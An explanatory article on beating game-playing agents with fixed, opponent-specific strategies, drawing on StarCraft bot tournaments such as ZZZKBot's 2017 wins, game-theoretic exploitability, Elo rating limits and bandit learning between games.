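# Beating game-playing AI with fixed, opponent-specific strategies, and what this shows about robustness

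## Games, strategies and the difference between strength and robustness

A game-playing program, which researchers usually call an agent, can beat almost every opponent it meets and still lose regularly to one particular plan. An opponent-specific strategy is a plan chosen because it works against one named agent, whether or not it works against others. The plan is often fixed, meaning that its user settles it before play and does not revise it based on the results of earlier games. Most of the evidence about such plans comes from tournaments for the video game StarCraft: Brood War, where programmers have long written openings for particular rivals, and from researchers' attacks on KataGo, a Go program that outplays human professionals.

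The target is the agent whose weakness the plan exploits (research papers often call it the "victim"). Its strength is how well it does on average over some collection of opponents, and its robustness is how well it does against the hardest opponent it could face. A program can be very strong but not very robust, and a little game theory shows how.

### How StarCraft and Go work

In StarCraft each player picks one of three races, gathers minerals and gas, and spends them on buildings, research and fighting units, with the aim of destroying the other side's army and base. Both players act at once. Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues note in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* that the game runs at 24 frames a second, which leaves a program about 42 milliseconds before the situation changes. A "fog of war" hides the parts of the map that a player has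 not explored, so a player has to send a scout to find out what the opponent is building. A build order is the planned sequence of workers, buildings and units that opens a game. Liquipedia's *Build order* page gives the example of an opening that produces a strong early economy but leaves the base vulnerable to some attacks. Most openings involve a similar trade-off. A rush gives up economic growth to put everything into a very early attack. A greedy opening neglects defence to grow faster, and a safe opening spends resources on defences that are wasted if no attack comes.

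Go has no hidden information. Two players take turns placing a black or white stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, or "eyes", is permanently safe, because the attacker cannot fill both at once. A player may pass, two passes in a row end the game, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Human players usually agree which stranded stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, common in computer Go, instead count the board exactly as it stands, so a hopeless but uncaptured stone can prevent the territory around it from counting for the opponent.

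### Strategies, best responses and game value

Both are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If draws are impossible, the two players' chances of winning add up to 100%.

A pure strategy specifies what a player will do in every possible situation. In rock-paper-scissors, it is a single choice, such as rock. In StarCraft, it is an enormous conditional plan (if the scout finds no defences, attack; if it finds some, build more workers). A mixed strategy picks between pure strategies at random, with set probabilities. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent strategy.

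The game value is the result a player can guarantee when both sides play optimally. Write $u(\tau,\sigma)$ for a challenger's chance of winning with strategy $\tau$ against a target that uses $\sigma$. Then the challenger's game value is

$$v=\max_{\tau}\min_{\sigma}u(\tau,\sigma)=\min_{\sigma}\max_{\tau}u(\tau,\sigma).$$

The left-hand expression is the most the challenger can guarantee, and the right-hand expression is the least the target can hold the challenger to. John von Neumann proved that the two are equal for games with finitely many pure strategies, a result known as the minimax theorem. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least the game value against any opponent.

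Exploitability measures how far a given agent falls short of that guarantee. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define it as what a best-responding adversary wins beyond its own game value:

$$\mathrm{expl}(\sigma)=\max_{\tau}u(\tau,\sigma)-v.$$

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero for an equilibrium strategy. The maximum runs over every legal strategy, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so exploitability measures robustness rather than strength.

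### A worked example

Suppose the players' choice of openings alone determines their chances of winning a StarCraft match, as shown below. The numbers are made up, but players of the game recognise the pattern. A rush kills a greedy player before the extra economy helps, a safe player survives the rush and comes out ahead, and a greedy player outgrows a safe one.

| Challenger's chance of winning | Target rushes | Target plays greedy | Target plays safe |
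|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger rushes | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Challenger plays greedy | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| Challenger plays safe | 70% | 35% | 50% |

The target plays greedy 60% of the time, safe 30% and rush 10%. The challenger's chances with each opening are then

- always rush: 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 50 = 62%
- always greedy: 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.1 × 20 = 51.5%
- always safe: 0.6 × 35 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 70 = 43%

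The players have the same options and the same chances, so the game value is 50% for each. Playing rush 3/13 of the time, greedy 4/13 and safe 6/13 guarantees this value. Against that mixture, rush wins (3 × 50 + 4 × 80 + 6 × 30)/13 = 50% of the time, and the same calculation gives 50% for greedy and safe, so no opponent can expect to win more than half the time. The target plays greedy about twice as often as this mixture does, and its exploitability is 62 − 50 = 12 percentage points.

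A challenger who used the equilibrium mixture against this target would win exactly half the games and miss those 12 points. Li and Huang's paper starts from this trade-off, in which equilibrium play is safe but gains nothing extra from a flawed opponent.

Now suppose the target controls its units more skilfully than the challenger, which lowers the challenger's chance of winning by ten percentage points in every matchup. (In a real game, better control would help more in some matchups than in others.) The challenger now wins only 40% of games when both sides choose the same opening. Its game value is also 40%, because subtracting the same amount from every cell doesn't change how the strategies compare. Always playing greedy wins 41.5% of games and always playing safe wins 33%, but the weaker challenger still wins 52% by always rushing.

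The target's exploitability is still 52 − 40 = 12 points, although it now loses 52% of games to the rush instead of 62%. Exploitability alone therefore does not determine who wins. If we subtract fifteen points instead of ten, exploitability is still 12, but the rush wins only 47% of games, because the target's lead in general skill is large enough to make up for its weakness.

Against an equally skilled target, the challenger needs only a rough idea of the target's habits. If the target plays greedy with probability $g$ and safe with probability $s$, a rush wins $50+30g-20s$ percent of games, which is more than half whenever the target plays greedy more than two-thirds as often as it plays safe. The margin is small against the more skilful target. If that target shifted from 60% greedy and 30% safe to 55% and 35%, the rush's win rate would drop from 52% to 49.5%.

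### Why one unchanging plan is enough

In the example, the best reply to a randomising target was a single opening. The same reasoning applies to any fixed target strategy, mixed or not. Once the target's strategy is fixed, each of the challenger's pure strategies has a definite chance of winning, here 62%, 51.5% and 43%. If the challenger mixes them with probabilities $x_1, x_2, x_3$, the overall chance in percent is the weighted average $62x_1+51.5x_2+43x_3$, which cannot be larger than the largest of the three numbers. For instance, rushing in four games out of five and playing greedy in the fifth gives 59.9%. A mixture can equal the best pure strategy only if it never uses a worse one.

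The argument works for any finite number of pure strategies, so it holds for full-length StarCraft and Go as well as for a three-by-three table. Every unchanging strategy has a best response that is a pure strategy, so the exploiter does not have to randomise, learn or adjust anything between games. The target's randomness makes each game hard to predict but does not protect it over many games.

An agent may adapt within a game, as when a bot (the usual word for a StarCraft agent) scouts a rush and builds defences, or across games, as when it changes its openings after seeing which ones won. Ontañón and colleagues draw the same line between in-game and inter-game learning. A strategy in the game-theoretic sense covers every situation, so it already includes adaptation within a game. A target that starts each game from the same program is therefore unchanging, however cleverly it reacts during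 play. A frozen agent, whose program and learned parameters stay the same while someone attacks it, is also unchanging. The best response may react within the game too, so a "fixed plan" need not be a list of moves chosen in advance.

The result does not cover a target that adapts across games. *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, describes how the AIIDE StarCraft competition, an annual contest between bots, has since 2012 let entrants save files between rounds and read them back. In 2017 a bot called Iron, which did not learn from round to round, led for most of the event. Iron's play did not get worse, but two bots that chose their strategies from past results overtook it near round 85 of 110 as they gathered more data.

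The result also guarantees only that a good pure strategy exists, and finding it may be very hard in a game as large as Go. The strategy can also do badly against other opponents. An exploiter that always rushes loses 70% of games to an equally skilled player who always plays safe, so its own exploitability is 20 points, higher than that of the target it beats.

### Cycles and self-play

Rush strategies beat greedy ones, greedy ones beat safe ones, and safe ones beat rush strategies. Such a cycle is called intransitivity, and no ranking from best to worst can represent it. In *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games*, Tavares (2017) observed cycles among actual StarCraft bots too. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists Go and chess among the games that people consider mostly transitive, and contrasts both with the highly non-transitive StarCraft II.

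Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their proof, strategies use their early moves as a code to recognise each other while either side can still win. They then win or lose on purpose, following any chosen table of results. Such strategies are bad at Go, so the theorem has little bearing on good players. Czarnecki and colleagues also hypothesised that cycles are plentiful at middling skill and shrink at the highest levels, like the outline of a spinning top, and they supported this with data from nine games.

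If that held for trained programs, few weaker opponents should be able to beat a very strong agent. But the hypothesis concerns strategies close to equilibrium, and an agent can have a high average score without being close to equilibrium. The skilful target above would win 60% of its games against a less skilful but equally greedy copy of itself and still lose to the rush. Czarnecki and colleagues pointed out that human players had found exploits in OpenAI Five, an agent that plays the video game Dota 2, and argued that cycles may be a bigger problem for algorithms than for people.

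One reason is that these agents learn through self-play, training on games against copies of themselves. For example, suppose an agent always plays greedy and then learns the best response to its current strategy. It switches to rushing, which beats greedy 80% of the time. It then switches to safe, which beats rushing 70% of the time, and then to greedy, which beats safe 65% of the time. Each new strategy beats the previous one, but after three rounds the agent is back where it started. Its exploitability goes from 30 points to 20, then 15, then back to 30.

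Developers of large systems reduce this circling by training an agent against a population of agents, such as its past versions. Czarnecki and colleagues proved, for an idealised class of games, that such training converges if the population is large enough compared with the number of strategies at the agent's level. In Go that number may be astronomically large. The agent also gets no direct practice against a strategy that no agent in the population uses.

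### What ratings leave out

People usually report the strength of a game-playing agent as a rating, most often on the Elo scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player $i$ has one number $r_i$, and the predicted chance that $i$ beats $j$ depends only on the difference:

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

A rating lead of 70 points corresponds to winning about 60% of games. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that when all pairs play equally often, ratings stop changing once each player's predicted total wins against all opponents match its actual total. Quite different sets of individual results can therefore produce the same ratings. Rock, paper and scissors, for example, all get the same rating, so the predicted win rate is 50% for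 every pairing.

A high average can hide a losing matchup, as the rush example shows. Suppose the skilful target plays in a league with 99 less skilful programs that all use the equilibrium mixture, and one program that is as skilled as those 99 but always rushes. Every program plays every other equally often. The target wins 60% of its games against each of the 99 and 48% against the rusher, so its average is 59.88%, compared with 60% if the rusher were absent. The rusher wins half its games against the 99, as they do against each other, so its one good matchup barely raises its rating. The target finishes about 70 Elo points above every other program, and the Elo formula therefore gives it about a 60% chance of beating the rusher, though it actually wins only 48% of those games.

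Ratings also depend on who plays whom. Suppose every win probability in that league stays the same, but the target plays only the rusher, while the rusher also plays the other 99 programs. The rusher's rating settles level with the 99, because it wins half its games against them, and the target's settles about 14 points below the rusher's. The target now ranks below 99 programs that it would beat 60% of the time. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that whenever the true win probabilities do not fit the Elo formula exactly, at least two schedules of matches lead to different final ratings for the same players. Their proof uses schedules like this one, in which the pairings form a tree, with no loops, and the rating gap between any two players who meet matches their win probability.

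The same kind of error has occurred with real Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to published results for seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. A version using AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version using its policy network, which suggests moves, in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. The fitted ratings wrongly made the policy version a 59% favourite over the value version and the value version a 58% favourite over Zen. Balduzzi and colleagues also noted that adding copies of an opponent that an agent beats raises the agent's rating. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), one agent wins most of its contests with each of two others but has the same Elo rating as one of them.

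Better statistics fix part of this. Balduzzi and colleagues gave each player a few extra numbers to capture cycles, and the revised formula predicted the right favourite in all three Go pairings. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) ranked their agents with two methods that do not assume transitivity, AlphaRank and Soft Condorcet Optimization. They also warned that developing agents against static opponents risks overfitting to those opponents' quirks, so they kept replacing the benchmark opponent with the latest champion. But all these methods start from a table of results between existing agents. If nobody entered the rusher in the league, the table has no row for it, and averaging the other rows cannot reveal that the target loses to it.

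Unlike a rating, exploitability does not depend on which players entered, but it is much harder to compute. Researchers can calculate it exactly in small games. For larger ones, they train a new agent to exploit the fixed one and use its score as an estimate, as in *NashPG* (2025). Partly for that reason, researchers tend to use the two measures for different games. *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) reports exploitability for games with hidden information, such as small versions of poker, and ratings for games where both players see everything, such as Go. Under that convention, a Go program gets a rating but no worst-case figure.

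## Writing a plan by hand for a known opponent: StarCraft tournaments

Programmers have been finding workable counter-strategies to StarCraft bots by hand since the first bot tournament in 2010, although nobody can calculate a best response. The Berkeley Overmind won that tournament, and most developers then focused on beating it. Martin Rooijackers, who wrote the bot LetaBot, described this in a 2017 history of the field for the gaming site Team Liquid, and he saw the same reaction to later champions.

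Most of the evidence comes from three annual tournaments. In AIIDE and CIG, which ran alongside an IEEE conference on computational intelligence and games, every bot plays every other bot dozens of times. In the Student StarCraft AI Tournament (SSCAIT), each pair of bots plays only one or two games before a knockout stage. A player's race (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) determines which units and buildings the player can make.

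### From a name to a tested counter

A tournament bot can read its opponent's player name, so its author can store a plan for each name. The name doesn't show which version of the program is playing, so the plan may fail if the opponent's author has submitted an update. Čertický and colleagues explain that the AIIDE 2017 organisers automatically re-entered any bot that had won at least 30% of its games the year before and whose author sent nothing new. Churchill and Kelly (2017), in *2017 Starcraft AI Competition*, list six returning bots among the 28 entrants, so anyone who had studied those six would meet the same programs again.

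The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition made it easy to study opponents. Since 2011 it has published every entrant's source code, partly so that newcomers could borrow from earlier bots. The organisers modelled the event on human tournaments, in which players know the maps and their opponents in advance. For 2017 the competition also published replays, survey answers in which authors described the weakest parts of their own bots, and the files that bots had saved during play.

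The programmer then looks for something the bot handles badly. Chris Coxe noted in *AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition*, his answers to the 2017 survey, that some bots play poorly after an opponent takes their gas supply, and others are vulnerable to a lure, a wall or a particular build order. If the programmer's bot can already play a suitable opening, the programmer may only need to assign that opening to the opponent's name. The organisers regarded this as ordinary practice, and one questionnaire from Memorial University of Newfoundland, which hosted the competition, has a heading for analysis of earlier bots and counters hard-coded against them.

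Testing takes longer. Coxe estimated that a game between two bots lasts about 30 seconds of real time at full speed. At that rate, 100 games against one opponent take 50 minutes on one machine, and 100 games against each of 27 opponents take 22.5 hours. He also recommended testing on several maps. In about 6% of 100-game tests, a counter with a true win rate of 50% will score at least 60% or at most 40%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games. Coxe warned that if the opponent learns between games, a counter that works at first may need dozens or hundreds of games before it clearly fails.

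LetaBot played Ximp in the 2014 SSCAIT final. LetaBot had relied on early rushes, and Ximp, a Protoss bot, defended itself while building a fleet of carriers, which are large late-game warships. The organisers let both authors change their bots before the match. Rooijackers, LetaBot's author, expected Ximp's author to prepare for a rush, so he copied the plan of another bot, IceBot, which had beaten Ximp earlier that year by attacking with tanks before the carriers were ready. He also switched on unfinished wall-building code in case Ximp rushed first. LetaBot won the match but lost one game, which Rooijackers blamed on the wall code.

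### Which rush punishes which weakness

Rooijackers also wrote a catalogue of rushes and their counters for Team Liquid in January 2017. Four of them correspond to common flaws in bots.

| Flaw in the target | Rush that punishes it | What stops the rush |
|---|---|---|
| Its workers do not fight back, or only one does | Worker rush: send workers to attack at the very start | Keep making workers and pull damaged ones out of the fight |
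| Its first defences come late | 4-pool: a Zerg player makes fast, cheap fighters called zerglings as early as possible | A Protoss player builds two cannons and blocks the gap with workers; a Zerg player makes zerglings early too and adds a defensive building |
| It builds a second base before it has defences | Bunker rush: a Terran player builds a fortified shelter for soldiers beside the enemy base | Workers attack the bunker |
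| It ignores an enemy worker inside its base | Cannon rush: a Protoss player builds cannons in or near the enemy base | Chase the worker, or attack first |

A 4-pool is named after the four workers every player starts with. Instead of adding workers, the Zerg player saves the first 200 minerals for a spawning pool, the building that unlocks zerglings. The zerglings arrive when most opponents have workers but few or no soldiers, so the workers have to fight. In 2015 not many bots had code for fighting with workers, according to the organisers' report, AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2015).

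Developers often fixed a weakness only partially. Rooijackers recalled early bots that lost all their workers to a single enemy scout. Most developers responded by sending one worker to fight the scout, and attackers then sent several workers. At SSCAIT 2016, LetaBot beat the Terran bot Iron with a worker rush, even though Iron was the successor to Stone, the first bot to specialise in worker rushes. LetaBot also beat krasi0, another leading bot, this way. Krasi0's developer soon improved its defence, but SSCAIT did not accept uploads during the tournament, so the vulnerable version had to keep playing.

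Results for Overkill, a Zerg bot, show how much the defender's opening can matter. Jay Scott, who wrote the bot Steamhammer, tallied Overkill's AIIDE 2015 records in *what Overkill learned*. Against the 4-pool specialist ZZZKBot, Overkill won 46% of the 80 games in which it built an early spawning pool and lost all 16 in which it used either of its two greedier openings. Sixteen games is a small sample, but an opening with a true win rate of 20% would lose 16 in a row only about 3% of the time.

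### ZZZKBot's list of names

Coxe, a software engineer, began writing ZZZKBot's predecessor in July 2015 for that year's CIG tournament. He planned to throw it away if it did badly, but it won. In *Releases*, his notes to the later versions, Coxe (2017) still called the program a "cheesy kamikaze 4-pool bot". It never builds a second base, and once a fight starts it does little except choose targets.

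By the 2017 AIIDE tournament, ZZZKBot had four rushes. Besides the 4-pool, it could attack with zerglings with a speed upgrade ("speedlings"), with hydralisks, which shoot from a distance, or with mutalisks, which fly. It could also skip the rush and go straight to guardians, slow flying units that outrange most defences. For some opponents, identified by player name, Coxe chose the rush and the number of defensive buildings in advance. Two other settings indicated whether to expect a worker rush or an early second base protected by cannons.

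| Tournament | ZZZKBot's place | Rushes available | How it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIIDE 2015 | 2nd of 22 | 4-pool, speedlings | Opponent's name |
| CIG 2016 | 4th of 16 | Same program as AIIDE 2015 | Opponent's name |
| AIIDE 2016 | 2nd of 21 | Mutalisks added | Opponent's name |
| CIG 2017 | 1st of 20 | Much as in 2016 | Opponent's name |
| AIIDE 2017 | 1st of 28 | Hydralisks added | Opponent's name, then past results |
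| CIG 2018 | 7th of 27 | Same as AIIDE 2017 | Opponent's name, then past results |

At AIIDE 2015 it won 87.83% of its games, just behind tscmoo's 88.52%. Its games averaged 6 minutes 35 seconds, less than half the tournament average. UAlbertaBot came fourth with 80.2%, but it was the only entrant to win more than half its games against every other bot. If the organisers had ranked the bots by their worst matchup instead of their average, UAlbertaBot would have come first.

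After that tournament the organisers matched ZZZKBot against Djem5, a strong Russian player. Djem5 sent a worker to scout, saw the rush coming and built cannons. ZZZKBot kept sending zerglings into them until it had no defence left, and it lost the second game the same way. The organisers predicted in their report that ZZZKBot would do less well the next year, now that everyone knew its strategy, but it came second again. Coxe never meant it to play people. According to ZZZKBot's project page, it lost to the professional player Stork in October 2017 but beat two amateurs.

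### The two wins of 2017

The version that won CIG 2017 did not learn. It saved the result of every game but never used the data, and Coxe answered "No" to the entry form's question about learning (Coxe, 2017, *2017 IEEE CIG StarCraft AI Competition*). Every opponent therefore faced a plan that Coxe had chosen before the tournament.

The official results page, now hosted by the South Korean university GIST, places ZZZKBot first and tscmoo second but gives no percentages in its text. In *CIG 2017 crosstable* (2017), Scott used the published game records to calculate win rates of 75.43% for ZZZKBot, 73.50% for tscmoo and 66.51% for the newcomer PurpleWave. These figures are approximate. Part of the results file was corrupt, and the organisers told Scott they had altered it to compensate for errors in the tournament software. The official 2017 rates for eleven other bots, which Scott later listed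 in *CIG 2018* (2018), differ from his calculations by between 1 and 11 percentage points.

Six or seven weeks after submitting that version, Coxe entered a new one in AIIDE 2017. It still began with his settings for each name, but it could now change them between games. After a win, it used the same settings the next time it met that opponent in the same circumstances, such as map and starting position. After a loss, it kept them if it had won at least 80% of its games against that opponent or had lost no more than four. Otherwise it tried settings that had won against the same opponent in other circumstances or, if there were none, picked some at random. Coxe admitted to bugs in this code, including one that occasionally left the bot waiting for a defensive building that it never started.

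The 80% rule did not change successful plans. In Scott's CIG figures, ZZZKBot won more than 80% of its games against 12 of its 19 opponents. If the new rule had applied at CIG, ZZZKBot would mostly have used the same plan throughout against those 12, and switching would have mattered mainly against the other seven.

Churchill and Kelly reported these results for the leading six bots at AIIDE 2017:

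| Bot | Race | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| ZZZKBot | Zerg | 83.11% |
| PurpleWave | Protoss | 82.35% |
| Iron | Terran | 81.52% |
| cpac | Zerg | 71.01% |
| Microwave | Zerg | 70.86% |
| CherryPi (Facebook) | Zerg | 69.09% |

Each pair of bots played 110 games, for a total of 41,580. ZZZKBot won 25 more games than PurpleWave out of the nearly 3,000 each played, a gap small enough to be luck. The top three were very different programs. PurpleWave chose among many professional-style strategies based on its earlier results, while Iron opened with the same build order every time and reacted to what it saw.

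Churchill and Kelly also found a cycle that included all of the top ten. Each bot in this list beat the next, and the last beat the first: ZZZKBot, PurpleWave, Steamhammer (10th), CherryPi, Iron, Microwave, Arrakhammer (8th), Tyr (9th), cpac, and McRave (7th).

A single upset can create a cycle that long, so its length alone is not strong evidence of intransitivity. If ten bots each beat everyone ranked below them, except that the tenth beats the first, they also form a ten-bot cycle. The AIIDE cycle contains four wins by a lower-placed bot over a higher-placed one, out of 45 pairings among the top ten. Churchill and Kelly did not give the margins. Two evenly matched bots would finish 60 games to 50, or further apart, about 40% of the time, so some of the four upsets may be due to chance.

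Two of these matchups had the opposite winner at CIG. PurpleWave won 63% of its games against ZZZKBot, and ZZZKBot won 83% against McRave, although McRave reportedly failed to play about a quarter of its games because of a map problem. PurpleWave and McRave both had newer versions by AIIDE, and ZZZKBot could now switch rushes, so the cause of the reversals is unclear. They suggest that an advantage over a particular opponent can disappear within weeks.

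### How much did the settings for each opponent matter?

Coxe thought that the stored settings mattered. He deleted them in version 1.6.0, released on 1 November 2017, and wrote in ZZZKBot's version history, *Changes*, that the next release was weaker than both tournament winners for that reason. But he gave no win rates, and the same release repaired faults in the learning code, so even a before-and-after comparison could not have separated the effects of the two changes.

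Some match results support him. Scott watched replays from CIG 2017 and found that ZZZKBot had a special build for UAlbertaBot. It won 82% of its games against UAlbertaBot, and no other bot won more than 70%. Only PurpleWave and CasiaBot, both newcomers, won more than half their games against ZZZKBot. Coxe had had less chance to study them, but they may simply have defended better. Scott thought CasiaBot's build orders were sound and that it could have won nearly every game with slightly more cautious play.

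The clearest example comes from CIG 2018, where ZZZKBot finished seventh but was the only bot to win more than half its games against the champion, Locutus (Scott, *CIG 2018 detailed results are out*, 2018). In a comment below that post, Locutus's author relayed Coxe's explanation that he had set ZZZKBot to open with speedlings instead of a 4-pool specifically against Locutus. Locutus's author added that the speedling attack also happened to exploit a new bug in how Locutus added cannons when an attack came later than expected. Coxe may not have known about the bug, in which case his plan worked partly by luck.

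Bots' general weakness against rushes explains most of ZZZKBot's success at least as well as tailoring does. In the other CIG 2017 matchups that Scott checked, ZZZKBot played its usual 4-pool, and he saw no other tailored builds. Coxe said the bot's only strength was that so many existing bots were vulnerable to cheap early attacks. A 4-pool that beats AIUR 93% of the time and Overkill 90% of the time is a good plan against this whole field, and using it doesn't require knowing which bot the opponent is.

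However, the settings could have decided who won AIIDE even if they explained only a small part of ZZZKBot's 83% score. ZZZKBot finished 0.76 percentage points ahead of PurpleWave. Each of its 27 opponents accounted for about 1/27 of its overall score, so an improvement of 0.76 × 27 ≈ 21 points against a single bot would have accounted for that lead. At CIG, ZZZKBot's and MegaBot's scores against UAlbertaBot differed by 12 points, which was worth 12/19, or about 0.6 points, overall. Rushing probably put ZZZKBot near the top, and the settings could have moved it up a place or two.

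According to Coxe's version history, release 1.9.1 has no settings for particular opponents, while the copy that has played on SSCAIT since July 2024 has them and is otherwise identical apart from its version number. Someone could test the effect of these settings directly by running both versions against the same opponents on the same maps, with their learning files empty at the start, and comparing the results for each opponent. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Version 1.9.1 also lets a user mark each stored plan either as a hint, which the bot may abandon after losses, or as fixed for all future games. If both versions used fixed plans, the test would measure the effect of the settings without the influence of learning.

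### The predicted end of rush bots

In his January 2017 post cataloguing the rushes, Rooijackers predicted that they would stop working against almost all the top bots. He wrote that most of those bots could already defend against nearly any one-base attack, and that their developers would soon fix the remaining weaknesses. Rushes would then work only against greedy openings, and bots that could only rush would lose their places at the top. He later restated this prediction, saying that such bots would no longer reach the top three of any major tournament. He expected LetaBot to stop them at the next CIG.

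ZZZKBot won that CIG, taking 53% of its games against LetaBot, and then won AIIDE. It had several rushes and some late-game units, but it never expanded, and in September 2017 Coxe described it as a "cheesy N-trick pony" with little or no follow-up. By any ordinary reading, the forecast was wrong for 2017.

For CIG 2018, Coxe corrected three faults in ZZZKBot's learning code and restored settings for some opponents, but he left the underlying strategies unchanged. ZZZKBot fell from first place to seventh, and it did not make the top three at AIIDE either. Since its rushes had not changed, the most natural explanation is that its opponents had improved. Rooijackers had correctly predicted that authors would repair their bots' defences, but he expected it to happen about a year too soon.

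A reader of the forecast pointed out that if rush bots disappeared, greedy bots could take advantage, and someone would then have to rush occasionally to punish them. Rooijackers agreed.

### SAIDA's reactive plan

SAIDA, the winner of AIIDE 2018, was also hand-coded, but its developers, a team at Samsung in South Korea, told MIT Technology Review that they had programmed it to choose its strategy based on the opponent's approach. They were also working on a version that used reinforcement learning, but it was not ready in time. The second- and third-place bots, from Facebook and a group in China, used more modern machine-learning methods.

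Samsung SDS's *SAIDA Bot* (2018) explains that the program gathers information with scouting units and with scans, a Terran ability that briefly reveals part of the map. It uses this information to change strategy and time its attacks. Scouting can reveal what an opponent is building even if that opponent is new or its author has just rewritten it, cases where a list of names is no help. But the programmers have to write a good response to each thing the scout might find. Eight developers began work on SAIDA in January 2018, while Coxe was a hobbyist who usually worked on ZZZKBot just before a deadline. This difference in effort might explain SAIDA's win, so the win cannot show that reacting is better than preparing for named opponents.

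SAIDA's opening was nevertheless easy to predict, but predicting it was of little use without a plan that could also beat what SAIDA did next. Scott's *AIIDE 2018 what Steamhammer learned* reports that Steamhammer recognised the same opening, an early factory, in 91 of its 100 games against SAIDA. Steamhammer's three openings designed to counter early factories won no games. It won three games in all, with two other openings that it tried after the counters had failed.

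## Using a fixed plan against an opponent that learns or is updated

A plan that beats a bot can stop working if the bot switches openings after enough losses or its author uploads a version that handles the plan better. The bot can switch on its own in the middle of a tournament, but only to an opening that its author has already written. Adding a new response requires the author to notice the problem and find time to fix it.

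### How bots learn between games

In the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition, each bot has one folder to read from and another to write to. Under the 2025 *Tournament Rules*, the server copies the written files into the reading folder after every bot has played every other bot once on the current map. By the time two bots meet again, each can therefore read the results of all their earlier games. The organisers recommend keeping one file per opponent and adding to it after each game.

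Most entrants use these files. When Scott checked the folders of the 13 bots in *AIIDE 2020*, 11 had saved data. UAlbertaBot recorded wins and losses for each of its strategies. BananaBrain, a Protoss bot, also recorded the map, the length of the game and its estimate of the opponent's strategy.

Scott's Zerg bot Steamhammer keeps a longer record, described in *the opponent model in Steamhammer 1.4*. It includes the bot's opening, the opponent's apparent plan, the winner, and when combat units and flying units were first seen. Before the next game, the program predicts the opponent's plan by counting the plans it has recorded for that opponent, giving recent games more weight. A configuration file lists openings to use against each predicted plan. The program can recognise seven plans, such as a worker rush or an undefended second base, but Scott admitted that it often got them badly wrong.

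A bot can also ignore the opponent's plan and simply compare how often its own openings have won. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. The opening with the best record is the safest choice for the next game, but an opening with hardly any record might turn out to be better. Suppose a bot has two openings, one with 3 wins in 10 games and another that lost its only game. Three standard rules treat them quite differently:

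- Epsilon-greedy picks an opening at random with a small probability ε and otherwise plays the one with the best record. With ε set to 10%, the bot plays the barely tested opening in 5% of games.
- UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", adds a bonus for uncertainty. After $t$ games in total, an opening that has won a fraction $\bar x_i$ of its $n_i$ games scores $\bar x_i+\sqrt{2\ln t/n_i}$, and the bot plays the opening with the highest score. Here the scores are 0.99 and 2.19, so it plays the barely tested opening next.
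- Thompson sampling draws a plausible win rate for each opening at random, from a range that narrows as results come in, and plays the opening with the higher draw. If every win rate is equally plausible at the start, the barely tested opening gets the higher draw 46% of the time.

### What a regret bound promises

A learner's regret is the number of extra wins it could have expected by playing its best opening from the start. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the best opening's chance of winning and that of opening $i$. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer proved in 2002 that the expected regret of the UCB rule after $T$ games is at most

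$$8\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}+\left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i\Delta_i.$$

The logarithm grows so slowly that the regret per game shrinks towards zero. Over enough games, the bot therefore plays its best opening almost every time.

The proof assumes that each opening's chance of winning never changes. An exploiter who repeats the same plan in every game satisfies this assumption, which helps the target. A plan that changed in response to the target's choices would be harder to learn against.

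However, regret compares the learner only with the best opening in its own repertoire. If every opening it has loses to the plan 85% of the time, a bot with no regret still loses 85% of its games. Given enough games, the learner will find a counter that is already in its repertoire, but it can't create a new one.

### A target with ten openings

Suppose the target has ten openings, and the plan beats nine of them 85% of the time and the tenth 20% of the time. The target tries each opening once and then keeps the best one for the rest of the match. In the first ten games, the plan wins 9 × 0.85 + 0.20 = 7.85 games on average. After that, it wins 20% of the time. Over 110 games, as at AIIDE 2017, it wins an average of 7.85 + 100 × 0.20 = 27.85 games.

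| Games in the match | Plan's expected wins, one counter among ten openings | Plan's expected wins, no counter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 (79%) | 1.7 (85%) |
| 10 | 7.9 (79%) | 8.5 (85%) |
| 19 | 9.7 (51%) | 16.2 (85%) |
| 110 | 27.9 (25%) | 93.5 (85%) |
| 290 | 63.9 (22%) | 246.5 (85%) |

The plan is a good choice only for matches of up to 19 games, unless the target has no counter. So it could be excellent in SSCAIT's short matches but poor in AIIDE's long ones.

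The example overstates how well the target would do, because one game per opening is not enough to show which is best. The good opening loses its only trial 20% of the time, and on average more than one of the nine bad openings wins its trial. If the target chose at random among the openings that had won, and never reconsidered, it would settle on the right one only 43% of the time, and the plan would win about 65 of the 110 games on average. Trying each opening three times raises the chance of a correct choice to 81% but takes 30 games, and the plan wins about 49. A sensible learner would keep updating after the trials, so it should do better than either, though not as well as the idealised target.

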